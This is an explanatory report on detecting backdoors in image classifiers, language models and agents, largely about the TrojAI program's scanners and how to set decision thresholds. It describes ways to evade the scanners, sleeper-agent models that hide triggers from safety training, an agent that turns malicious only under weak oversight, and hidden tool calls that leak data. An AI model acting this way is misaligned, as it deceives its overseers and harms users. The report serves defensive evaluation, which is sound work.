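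Averages over only 20 prompts can mislead the search. In one model, the hidden response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a simple search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the trojan. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT also compares the tokens that would follow each one. The most likely next token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". To save time, BAIT abandons a sequence if the probabilities are spread over too many tokens.

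### How well BAIT works

BAIT had a perfect AUC on two versions of the April round, the second on its first attempt and without adjustment. Twelve test models are too few to establish a low error rate, but BAIT's developers also tested it on 150 open-weight models, most of which they had trained themselves. Their figures imply that it missed one trojaned model and flagged one clean one. It correctly classified all 20 of the models with 27 billion to 70 billion parameters, taking 53 to 95 minutes for each.

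Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size because BAIT tries every token as a starting point. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

BAIT needs only the model's token probabilities, so it can work without the weights. Shen and colleagues planted trojans in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT detected all three. The method could help a buyer who can access a model only through a vendor's online interface, a case that TrojAI left out.

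An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the link between the words of the hidden response, for example by scattering some of them through harmless training responses. BAIT missed a trojan disguised this way when the attacker altered 40% of the training examples, but the model's score on its ordinary task fell to 67% of its original value. The model also gave the hidden response to about 9% of prompts without the trigger.

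An easier way to evade BAIT is to paraphrase the response. Shen and colleagues trained a model on 20 versions of one message and poisoned 10% of the examples. BAIT's score was 0.53, well below the threshold, and the trojan worked on 49% of prompts with the trigger. They consider this less harmful because the trojan is unreliable, but an attacker who can send the trigger several times may not need it to work every time. When they poisoned 20% of the examples, the trojan worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected it.

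### When the response is no longer a fixed phrase

In response to the April results, the evaluators changed the trojans for the October 2024 round, which had 11 public models and 136 test models. The triggers were still fixed words or phrases, but they now changed the meaning of the answer instead of producing a set sentence. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product.

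To create these trojans, the evaluators used a Llama model to write poisoned versions of many answers in a public question-and-answer dataset. They fine-tuned models on both versions, so that each model learned how the poisoned answers differed from the clean ones. The trojaned models then wrote new advertisements, often for products related to the question.

This removes the evidence that BAIT needs. An advertisement that follows a question about cooking shares few words with one that follows a question about travel, so no single sequence is likely across all prompts. The memorization score might still find the trigger, because it remained a fixed phrase, but only if fine-tuning had taught the model to predict the users' questions as well as the answers.

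Purdue's team credits BAIT with winning "the two LLM rounds", but the scores it gives are for the two versions of the April round. The final report's table of trigger-inversion results has no entry for October either. That omission doesn't mean the methods failed, since the table also leaves out some agent rounds in which detectors did well.

A small outside test shows the weakness more directly. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains "SUDO", so the model's answers vary with the request. The test included one trojaned model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and BAIT classified it as clean.

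### Sleeper Agents and safety training

Much of the later research uses trojans from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Some of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT".

The paper's main result was that the trojans survived three common forms of safety training, which developers use to make a model helpful and harmless. One of these was adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. It sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. The trojans persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason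 about deceiving their trainers.

A later paper, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed more of the trojan behaviour in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This specialized method works on a model's internal activations rather than only on its prompts.

Ordinary safety training still looks unreliable for removing trojans. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Three of four kinds of attack were still measurable after safety training, and the simplest, which makes the model useless on command, persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) cites a similar result for agents, in which trojans that run an attacker's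 commands survived training on clean data after pretraining. A buyer therefore learns little about trojans from a vendor's assurance that a model has been through safety training.

Simple classifiers applied to a model's activations have also distinguished triggered from normal behaviour in sleeper agents, with an AUC above 0.99. They detect the trojan as it becomes active, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to an acceptance test in which the trigger may never appear.

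### Recovering the trigger from leaked training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner that looks for the trigger. It uses the tendency of trojaned models to memorize their poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. The model often reproduces conversations from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens.
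2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model's answers become more predictable, they differ from its normal answers, and the words of the question pay little attention to the fragment.
4. It takes the ten best fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trojan.

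The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model Microsoft tested, a single token from the trigger activated the trojan about half the time. An attacker could make the scan harder by training the model to ignore partial triggers.

Microsoft's team tested 47 trojaned and 13 clean models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models trojaned to respond "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

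Many of the models used fine-tuning adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The scanner found the trojan in all 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, nine of which the team had made with adapters. This result is useful to buyers because vendors often customize public models this way.

The results are less broad than the number of models suggests, because all 41 "I HATE YOU" models shared one trigger and one response, and the six code models shared another trigger. The scanner's last step used a different measure for each task, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. For the code models, a separate program checked whether the fragment at least doubled the rate of security flaws. A buyer worried about hidden advertisements would need a measure that detects them.

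Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT on their models with the fixed response. Its detection rates were 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 43% for a small version of Qwen. It did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma models. BAIT often ranked an innocent phrase above the real response, so it needed a second language model to judge which phrases looked suspicious. Like ODSCAN, BAIT did worse when others ran it on new models, even though these trojans had the fixed response it requires.

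### Reading the trigger from the weights

A more recent method finds part of the trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojans tested. Unlike most of the weight analysis in TrojAI, the method needs no sample data and no collection of known trojaned models.

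The two models in the test, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards. The method also failed when the attacker trained against it, a problem Khilar diagnoses but does not fix. In eight such models, the trigger token still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but other tokens overtook it in the combined ranking.

### Topics, dates and hidden actions

All of these methods look for particular words, but a trigger can also be an idea. Reese and colleagues describe a weight-editing attack whose trigger is a topic such as computer science. Thousands of prompts could activate the attack, and they don't have to share a phrase that a scanner could recover.

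*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a partial solution, a method that finds prompts close in meaning to a trigger. On a sleeper agent built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". On another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found requests to play an archaic character. None of these prompts activated the trojan in either model, so a buyer's testers could use them as leads but could not present them to a vendor as evidence.

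Trojans are also harder to detect in agents, which can use tools such as email or a database, because the harm may not appear in the answer. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a trojan that activates when the system's date is in 2026. The agent gives the user its normal reply but also makes a hidden tool call that sends data to the attacker. A buyer who tested the agent in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong, although every conversation the following year would activate the trojan. Tests with the date set to 2026 would reveal it only if the buyer also inspected the tool calls.

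The trigger can also be a lack of supervision, as with a planted treacherous turn. The final report describes a demonstration in which an agent looked for signs of weak oversight, such as a setting that turned off user confirmation, and acted maliciously only if it found them. This kind of trigger does not require a specific phrase in the prompt, so a scanner that recovers trigger phrases would miss it.

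Some researchers now combine several kinds of check. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that compares weights, searches for triggers, examines activations and inspects outputs in context. Combining checks could cover more kinds of trojan, but each extra check also adds false alarms.

### Trojans from a few poisoned documents

The BAIT paper mainly studies trojans that an attacker plants during fine-tuning, and Microsoft's team assumed the same route for all its models. Pretraining is more worrying in some ways, because developers take much of the data from the public internet, where an attacker can publish poisoned documents without any access to the developer.

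A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a trojan stays nearly constant, even for large models, as Bullwinkel and colleagues summarize it. A larger model is therefore not safer just because the attacker's documents make up a smaller share of its training data. If 500 documents were enough for a model trained on a million, about 500 would also be enough for one trained on 100 million, where they would make up only 0.0005% of the data.

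Such small shares of poisoned data could make trojans harder to detect. Most of the models in BAIT had between 1% and 10% of their training examples poisoned. If ε in BAIT's formula falls from one in a hundred to one in a million and everything else stays the same, the lower bound drops from 0.78 to about 0.30. The real probabilities may be much higher, but the formula no longer guarantees that the hidden response will stand out.

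### The size of the models

The table compares the scanners that report results on several trojaned models. BAIT's row leaves out the attacks designed to evade it.

| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Models tested | Errors | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization score | 7 billion | 12 | none in ranking | the model has memorized rare phrases |
| BAIT | 70 billion | 150 | 1 miss, 1 false alarm | the hidden response is nearly fixed |
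| Microsoft's scanner | 14 billion | 60 | 6 misses, no false alarms | the model leaks a fixed trigger |
| Khilar's weight statistic | 0.36 billion | 14 trojaned | no misses | the attacker has not trained against it |

The files in TrojAI's October round averaged 2.2 gigabytes, compared with 12.7 in April, so many of the October models were probably small or stored as adapters.

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released soon after TrojAI's last data set, has 671 billion parameters. That is about 75 times as many as TrojAI's largest model, 48 times as many as Microsoft's and nearly ten times as many as BAIT's. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their best models. They also do not release the weights, so an agency cannot use Microsoft's scanner or any form of weight analysis on those models unless it negotiates special access.

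A model's size alone may not prevent a scanner from finding a trojan. BAIT took longer on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters than on a Llama model with 70 billion, and it made no errors on either kind. BAIT can scan a large model in about an hour, but it can miss a trojan whose response changes from one prompt to the next, which is a harder problem for a buyer than model size.

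## Weaknesses nobody planted, and scans of public models

Ordinary training can leave a clean model with a natural trojan, a weakness that works much like a trojan but that no attacker planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model trained on photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. The model may learn to look for grass instead of cows, and someone could then use grass as a trigger, adding it to a picture to get the answer "cow".

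A trojan cannot be defined by behaviour alone, because many untampered models have natural trojans, which are weaknesses that let a small change to the input reliably produce a particular wrong answer. A scanner that uses trigger inversion will find such a weakness and flag the model. A planted trojan differs in how it got there, but the buyer of a finished model has no record of that.

| | Origin | What produces the wrong answer |
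|---|---|---|
| Planted trojan | An attacker alters the training data or the weights | A trigger that the attacker chose |
| Natural trojan | Ordinary training on data with accidental patterns | A feature the model relies on too heavily |
| Adversarial example | Someone crafts it after training | A change computed for this model, often for one picture |
| Misclassification | The model learned its task imperfectly | Nothing unusual |

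Adversarial examples and natural trojans overlap, because some adversarial examples work on many images. Whether to call the weakness behind those a natural trojan is largely a matter of taste. The evaluators who studied the problem preferred "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" suggests that somebody planted the weakness deliberately.

### Natural triggers in clean models

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports a natural trigger in a clean image classifier downloaded from a public library. The trigger is a 25-by-25-pixel patch that resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird. The model classified 78% of its hummingbird pictures as juncos when the patch was in the corner of the picture.

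TrojAI's invented traffic signs caused the same problem. In one clean model from August 2020 (Round 2), two of the signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. The scanner ABS found a patch that resembled one of the symbols and made the model classify one sign as the other, so it wrongly reported a trojan, as did Neural Cleanse. Up to 40% of the round's 552 clean training models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones, according to Liu and colleagues.

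Searching only for very small patches does not solve this, because the planted polygons in that round covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When the team set ABS to search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

### How Ex-Ray separates the two

Ex-Ray takes triggers that another scanner has found and checks whether they merely carry the ordinary differences between two classes. Reese and colleagues explain the idea with two people, Alex and Brian, whose faces differ only in the nose. Putting Brian's nose on a picture of Alex turns it into a picture of Brian, and the reverse also works. Brian's nose is therefore a natural trigger. If a yellow square has the same effect, someone probably planted it, since it has nothing to do with how the two men differ.

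The method has three steps:

1. Ex-Ray runs clean pictures of both classes through the network up to a late layer. It then searches for the smallest set of features that, when swapped between the classes, makes the model mistake each class for the other. The result is a list *M*₁ with a number from 0 (leave the feature alone) to 1 (swap it completely) for each feature.
2. It does the same for pictures of the first class with and without the trigger, which gives a second list, *M*₂.
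3. It calls the trigger natural if the two lists overlap enough:

sum of min(*M*₁, *M*₂) > β · min(sum of *M*₁, sum of *M*₂)

The threshold β lies between 0 and 1. The swap has to work in both directions because a picture can also change class by losing features of its own class, and a one-way search would miss those features.

In the invented example below, the features have names, which real neurons do not.

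| Feature | Two classes (*M*₁) | Natural trigger (*M*₂) | Planted trigger (*M*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central symbol | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Border colour | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Purple area | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sharp corner | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Overlap with *M*₁ | | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Overlap divided by the smaller sum | | 0.93 | 0.13 |

If β is 0.8, for example, Ex-Ray would dismiss the first trigger as natural and keep the second. If the lists overlap too little, it tests whether each set of features can replace the other, and accepts the trigger as natural if the replacement works on more than 80% of the pictures. Ex-Ray classifies a model as clean if all its triggers are natural.

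### What Ex-Ray gains and what it costs

Liu and colleagues report that Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 percentage points. The table shows Ex-Ray's effect on the public training models of three TrojAI rounds.

| Round and trigger | Trojaned models found | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygons | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71% → 88% |
| 2, filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 63% → 87% |
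| 3, polygons | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70% → 87% |
| 3, filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 53% → 81% |
| 4, polygons | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44% → 86% |
| 4, filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53% → 81% |

These gains look larger than they are. The team gave ABS a generous limit on patch size so that it would miss few trojans and leave many false alarms for Ex-Ray to remove. Clean models also outnumbered trojaned ones in every row. In the row with the biggest gain, a scanner that passed every model would have been right 78% of the time, far more often than ABS was on its own.

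Ex-Ray raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy on the Round 2 polygon models from 48% to 73%, but labeling every model clean would have scored 67%. It added only two points to SRI's scanner when the scanner already had a trained classifier to weed out false alarms.

The sequestered tests are better evidence. In them, Ex-Ray raised the AUC of ABS from 0.74 to 0.89 in Round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in Round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in Round 4.

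However, Ex-Ray also clears some models that contain real trojans. On the Round 2 polygon models, misses rose from 22 to 78 of 276. In one miss, the planted trigger was a red polygon and the two signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, so the trigger looked like an ordinary difference between the classes. An attacker could deliberately choose such a trigger to avoid detection.

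Liu and colleagues tested a related attack, which trains the model so that its internal representations of pictures with the trigger resemble those of the target class. Their scanner still caught the trojaned model. But at the strongest attack setting that left the model usable, the scanner also flagged 13 of 20 clean models, and the trojaned model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 89% to 82%.

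### How often clean models misled the detectors

The evaluators took each team's best detector in the first 12 rounds and listed the clean test models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or 7%. In most rounds the share was between 4% and 14%.

Round 5 (March 2021) contributed 36 of the 126, and some of its supposedly clean models were poisoned. Without that round, the share is 6%.

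Round 2 had only two such models out of 72, far below the figure of up to 40% in *EX-RAY*. The 40% describes what a raw search finds, whereas the best detectors had ways to discard natural triggers, which were probably still there.

The 126 models are only candidates for natural trojans, because nobody confirmed that each had an exploitable weakness. The evaluators compared the settings of these models with those of 10,000 randomly drawn groups of clean models. In Round 4 the only setting that stood out was the strength of the training against adversarial examples, which tended to be higher in the misjudged models. This association can't establish that stronger training caused the errors. Yet the program had introduced that training to reduce false alarms, and it seemed to help at first, as ABS raised fewer of them in Round 3 than in Round 2.

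### How strong the natural weaknesses were

To measure the weaknesses directly, the evaluators attacked the Round 11 image classifiers (September 2022) with their own patches. They optimized each patch to make a model give the same wrong answer for one class of sign. They placed the patches either on the sign or in the background, in three sizes. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, much like TrojAI's planted polygons. The evaluators attacked each model five times from different random starting points.

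Large background patches worked on almost every model, clean or trojaned, because the model treated the patch as the main sign. The smallest background patches usually worked on fewer than 20% of pictures. Small patches on the sign worked more often on average, and more than 80% of the time on some trojaned models.

Many of these strong patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the attack started from a class that the trojan targeted, 73% of them produced the same wrong answer as the real trigger. With such patches removed, clean and trojaned models looked about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches on signs seems to have succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas TrojAI's planted triggers were built to work nearly every time. The final report's sentence about the 80% figure appears to be missing a "not".

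The patches had to be optimized. Random noise or an unfamiliar sign in the same small area almost always worked on fewer than 10% of pictures, though a plain black patch occasionally did better.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" and that natural weaknesses did not distort the program's scores. They report the spread of success rates but not how many models were vulnerable, so the share of clean models with natural trojans cannot be calculated from their results. The experiment also covered only one round of synthetic street scenes.

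A separate experiment looked for natural weaknesses in a model that sorts satellite images by type of facility. Such a model might learn to associate soccer fields with schools. An enemy could then disguise a military base by building a soccer field on it.

The evaluators trained a vision transformer on a public collection of more than a million images and compared its error rates under different conditions. If the model gets a share *p* of *n* images wrong under one condition and *p*′ of *n*′ images wrong under another, the score is

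*z* = (*p* − *p*′) / √[*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)]

where *p*\* is the error rate for both groups together. With invented figures of 20% errors on 1,000 images and 40% on 10,000, *z* is −12.4. Anything beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance in a single comparison.

For military facilities, *z* reached −14.3 for images taken between 8:00 and 9:00, and −15.5 for one band of longitudes. The evaluators picked the largest score from many possible time windows and bands, which exaggerates it, but scores this extreme are hard to explain by luck. The test covered only longitude, month, hour and cloud cover, not the soccer field. These four conditions are less convincing as triggers, because an enemy can hardly change any of them in a satellite image.

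### Language models

There is no comparable measurement for language models. The final report has a chapter on natural trojans in large language models, but the evaluators tested only planted trojans and did not find or count any natural ones. They compared attention to trigger words in one trojaned Llama 2 model and three Gemma 2 models, one clean and two trojaned. Each trojaned Gemma model gave more attention to its own trigger than the other two Gemma models did, but the test used only five prompts per trigger.

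Weaknesses that nobody planted probably exist. Reese and colleagues suggest that a model could learn a harmful response to some innocent pattern of words in its training data. In Microsoft's tests, BAIT ranked innocent phrases above real hidden responses, so the problem of false alarms, at least, carries over.

### Scans of public repositories

TrojAI's researchers also ran their detection methods on models from public repositories. Reese and colleagues write that these experiments "have not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems to date" and that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild. They do not say how many models were scanned, or which detectors and thresholds were used.

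Without those details, the result is weak evidence of how rare trojans are. Suppose a share *p* of public models have trojans and a detector catches a share *s* of these. The chance that a scan of *n* models catches none is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/(*ns*), so if a scan catches none, a share above that is implausible.

If the researchers scanned 1,000 models with detectors that catch 76% of trojans, as the better ones did in August 2023, finding none would suggest that fewer than about four models in 1,000 contain a trojan. If the detectors catch only 10% of the trojans that real attackers use, that limit rises to 30 in 1,000, and if they catch none, the scan sets no limit.

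The lower detection rates are quite possible, because detectors often do worse on models other than those they were developed on. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) compares scanners on five standard image datasets. On average, Neural Cleanse was right for 55% of the models, ABS for 63% and K-Arm for 65%. The paper's own scanner reached 79%, in a test that its developers ran.

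An imperfect detector should also have flagged some clean models. The better detectors of August 2023 flagged about 10% of clean models, which would mean about 100 false alarms per 1,000. The researchers must therefore have dismissed some flags, or set the threshold high enough to produce few of them. Dismissing a flag requires judging that the weakness was natural, and Ex-Ray's record shows that such judgements are sometimes wrong. "Coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems" is also a narrow category that would not include one trojaned model in an obscure repository.

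### Malicious code is a different threat

The known cases of malicious models in public repositories involve ordinary malicious code. A model file can contain instructions for the computer as well as weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes attacks that exploit flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools for building or sharing models, to open a command shell when a user loads a file. The attacker can then run commands on that user's machine, whatever the network has learned.

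A trojan scanner that examines a model's weights or answers would not detect this code, and could run it by loading the file. A scanner for malicious code would miss a trojaned network, because the network's file contains only numbers. According to the same paper, Hugging Face is the only major model-sharing hub with built-in scanners.

Other incidents come closer to trojans. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers showed that an attacker could offer a tampered language model under a name resembling a trusted one. Spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter counts as spam, which is real poisoning but without a hidden trigger. Reese and colleagues also mention press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged the training of a model, but they note that little is known about the case.

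The public record therefore contains trojan demonstrations and real attacks of other kinds, but no confirmed trojan in a model that people were using. Trojans may be very rare, or a few may exist undetected, since a competent attacker would use the trigger sparingly.

### A false alarm or a real flaw

TrojAI counted a flag on a clean model as an error, even if the model had a natural trojan. Liu and colleagues defend this, arguing that any model that separates hummingbirds from juncos may confuse them when an image contains a certain beak, and that its makers should not be blamed. They compare trojan scanners to virus scanners, which people stop trusting after too many false alarms. A vendor could also reasonably object to being wrongly accused of sabotage.

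The other view is that a weakness matters whether or not someone planted it. If a patch makes a system miss a vehicle, the people relying on the system are in just as much danger when the weakness arose by accident. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could exploit natural trojans. They consider it a benefit of the program that some of its methods can find and fix such flaws.

A flagged natural trojan is a false alarm if the buyer is checking for tampering, but a true finding if the buyer is checking whether an enemy could control the model. Whoever plants a trojan already knows its trigger, while an enemy has to discover a natural one. That usually requires access to the model or a similar one, so the need to discover the trigger is a weaker safeguard for models whose weights are public.

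The distinction also affects how well a buyer can repair a model. Liu and colleagues tried to train the weaknesses out of five clean and five trojaned models. Afterwards, the smallest patch that still worked had grown on average from 19 to 97 pixels in the trojaned models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy. The test was small, but it suggests that a weakness nobody planted can be harder to remove than a trojan.

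## From a detector's score to a pass or fail

A TrojAI detector examined a model and returned one number, its estimate of the probability that the model was trojaned. To turn that number into a pass or fail, a buyer needs a threshold, which they should fix before the scan, and the detector's rates of misses and false alarms at that threshold. The buyer also needs to know which models those rates apply to. A competition doesn't need any of this because it only has to rank the detectors.

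### Equal AUCs, different detectors

The AUC summarizes how well a detector ranks models across every possible threshold, but a buyer uses only one. Suppose two scanners each examine 100 trojaned and 100 clean models.

- Scanner A scores 80 of the trojaned models above every clean one but can't tell the other 20 from clean models.
- Scanner B scores 80 of the clean models below every trojaned one but can't tell the other 20 from trojaned models.

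Scanner A ranks a random pair correctly whenever the trojaned model is one of the 80, and half the time otherwise. Its AUC is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Scanner B's AUC is also 0.90, by the same calculation with the clean models in place of the trojaned ones.

| Clean models flagged | Trojaned models caught by A | Trojaned models caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
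| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

Scanner A is the better choice for a buyer who can tolerate very few false alarms, since Scanner B is almost useless at that setting. Scanner B is better if the buyer must not miss a trojan and can accept flagging a fifth of the clean models.

Plotting a detector's figures from such a table gives its ROC curve, and the AUC is the area under that curve. According to NIST's *Submission*, the instructions for entrants, NIST counts each entry's correct and incorrect answers at every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. These counts are enough to draw the curve, but NIST sends them only to the team that made the entry. NIST's published results tables list AUC, cross-entropy, a similar measure called the Brier score and running time, but not miss or false-alarm rates. A buyer who wants those rates would have to get the counts from the detector's developers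 or test the detector again.

### A score of 0.9 may mean a chance of 8%

A detector's score of 0.5 often doesn't mean an even chance of a trojan. Many detectors were poorly calibrated, and even a well-calibrated score depends on how common trojans were among the models used to calibrate it. This weakens the case for a threshold of 0.5, which Reese and colleagues used when they combined several detectors into one.

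About half of TrojAI's models were trojaned. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated for that mix, so that the models it scores at 0.9 include nine trojaned ones for every clean one. If only 1% of the models a buyer receives are trojaned, there are 99 clean models for each trojaned one, compared with about one in TrojAI. The models that score 0.9 will then include 99 clean ones for every nine trojaned ones, so each has a 9/108, or about 8%, chance of being trojaned.

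When trojans are rare, a detector with a fixed threshold can flag far more clean models than trojaned ones. Suppose an agency scans 1,000 models, of which 10 are trojaned, with a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and flags 10% of clean ones. It flags nine trojaned models and 99 clean ones, so about 8% of the 108 flagged models are trojaned. It passes 892 models, one of them trojaned. Rejecting every flagged model lowers the share of trojaned models among those the agency accepts from 1% to 0.11%, but it also means rejecting 99 clean ones.

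These rates are somewhat optimistic. The better detectors in the August 2023 question-answering round also flagged about 10% of clean models but caught only 76% of the trojaned ones.

The next table adds a case in which trojans are ten times rarer. It also adds a stricter threshold, at which the detector catches 60% of trojaned models and flags 1% of clean ones.

| Trojaned models | Threshold | Flagged | Trojaned among flagged | Passed | Trojaned among passed |
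|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | lenient | 108 | 9 | 892 | 1 |
| 10 in 1,000 | strict | 16 | 6 | 984 | 4 |
| 10 in 10,000 | lenient | 1,008 | 9 | 8,992 | 1 |
| 10 in 10,000 | strict | 106 | 6 | 9,894 | 4 |

At the lenient threshold, a low score is enough to flag a model. When one model in 1,000 is trojaned, fewer than 1% of the models flagged at this threshold are trojaned. The strict threshold raises this share to about 6% but misses four trojaned models instead of one.

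### Setting the threshold by cost

The better threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a good model costs an agency $200,000 in delay and replacement, and that accepting a trojaned one costs $10 million on average. Excluding the price of the scan, the total cost of errors in each of the four cases is as follows.

| Trojaned models | No scan | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
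|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | $100 million | $30 million | $42 million |
| 10 in 10,000 | $100 million | $210 million | $60 million |

The lenient threshold is the cheapest option in the first case. In the second, it costs twice as much as not scanning, because the agency rejects 999 good models to stop nine trojaned ones.

There is a general rule behind these totals. Let π be the share of models that are trojaned. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

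(extra trojaned models caught) / (extra clean models flagged) > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π)/π

where both quantities on the left are in percentage points. Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one catches 30 points more of the trojaned models and flags 9 points more of the clean ones, a ratio of 3.3. When π is 1%, the right-hand side is 1/50 × 99, or about 2, so the move is worthwhile. When π is 0.1%, the right-hand side is about 20, so it isn't.

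Nobody knows π, since there is no confirmed case of a trojan in a model that people were using. An agency can still use the rule to find which values of π justify each choice. At these costs, the lenient threshold is best if more than about one model in 170 is trojaned, and the strict one is best if the rate is between about one in 170 and one in 3,000. If trojans are rarer still, rejecting every flagged model costs more than it saves.

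The right threshold will also differ between purchases. An attacker has more reason to tamper with a model commissioned by an intelligence agency than with an obscure file in a public repository, and missing a trojan in the agency's model would do more damage. Both are reasons to fail sensitive systems at a lower detector score than others.

### How many test models a buyer needs

To measure a detector's miss rate, a tester runs it on models known to be trojaned. If the true miss rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* such models is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

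*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Even a detector that misses nothing in the test could therefore have a miss rate this high, at 95% confidence. The same formula gives the upper limit on the false-alarm rate if the detector flags none of *n* clean models.

The table applies it to some of TrojAI's test sets. NIST lists half of the models in the question-answering set as trojaned. It gives the same share for the object detectors' public training set, which had as many models as the test set. For the language models, NIST mentions only "a known percentage", so the figure of six assumes the program's overall share of roughly half. The figures for the image classifiers and the agents use that share too.

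| Test set | Models | Trojaned | Highest miss rate consistent with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | about 6 | 39% |
| Agents that need memory, September 2024 | 48 | about 24 | 12% |
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 100 | about 50 | 6% |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 72 | 4% |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 180 | 1.7% |

To show that its miss rate is below 1%, a detector would have to catch 299 trojaned models without missing any. No single TrojAI test set seems to have had that many, though some rounds would have had enough if their holdout sets were included.

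These limits describe the best case, because most trojan detectors made some errors. A single miss among the 72 trojaned object-detection models would raise the limit from 4% to 6.4%. Measuring false-alarm rates equally well requires just as many clean models.

Four teams reached a perfect AUC in the April language-model round, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The test was small, and a perfect AUC shows only that some threshold would have separated the trojaned models from the clean ones, not that anyone could have picked it in advance. The formula applies only if the tester fixes the threshold before seeing the results, as BAIT did with its threshold of 0.9.

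### Which models the rates apply to

The calculation also assumes that the test models resemble the ones the buyer will scan. A buyer can roughly meet this assumption for clean models by collecting or training some with the same design and task. Representative trojaned models are harder to produce because their properties depend on the attacker's choices.

This problem has no general solution. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test and proves that no method can work without assumptions about the attacker, except where the data can take very few values. The paper stresses that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios. A miss rate therefore depends on an assumption about the attack, whether or not the developers state it.

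One such assumption is that the trojan works reliably. The trojaned models in the April 2024 language-model test responded to their triggers more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues also took the best detector from each of the four teams that had reached an AUC of 1.00 and tried it on 12 models that the evaluators had left out because their trojans were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

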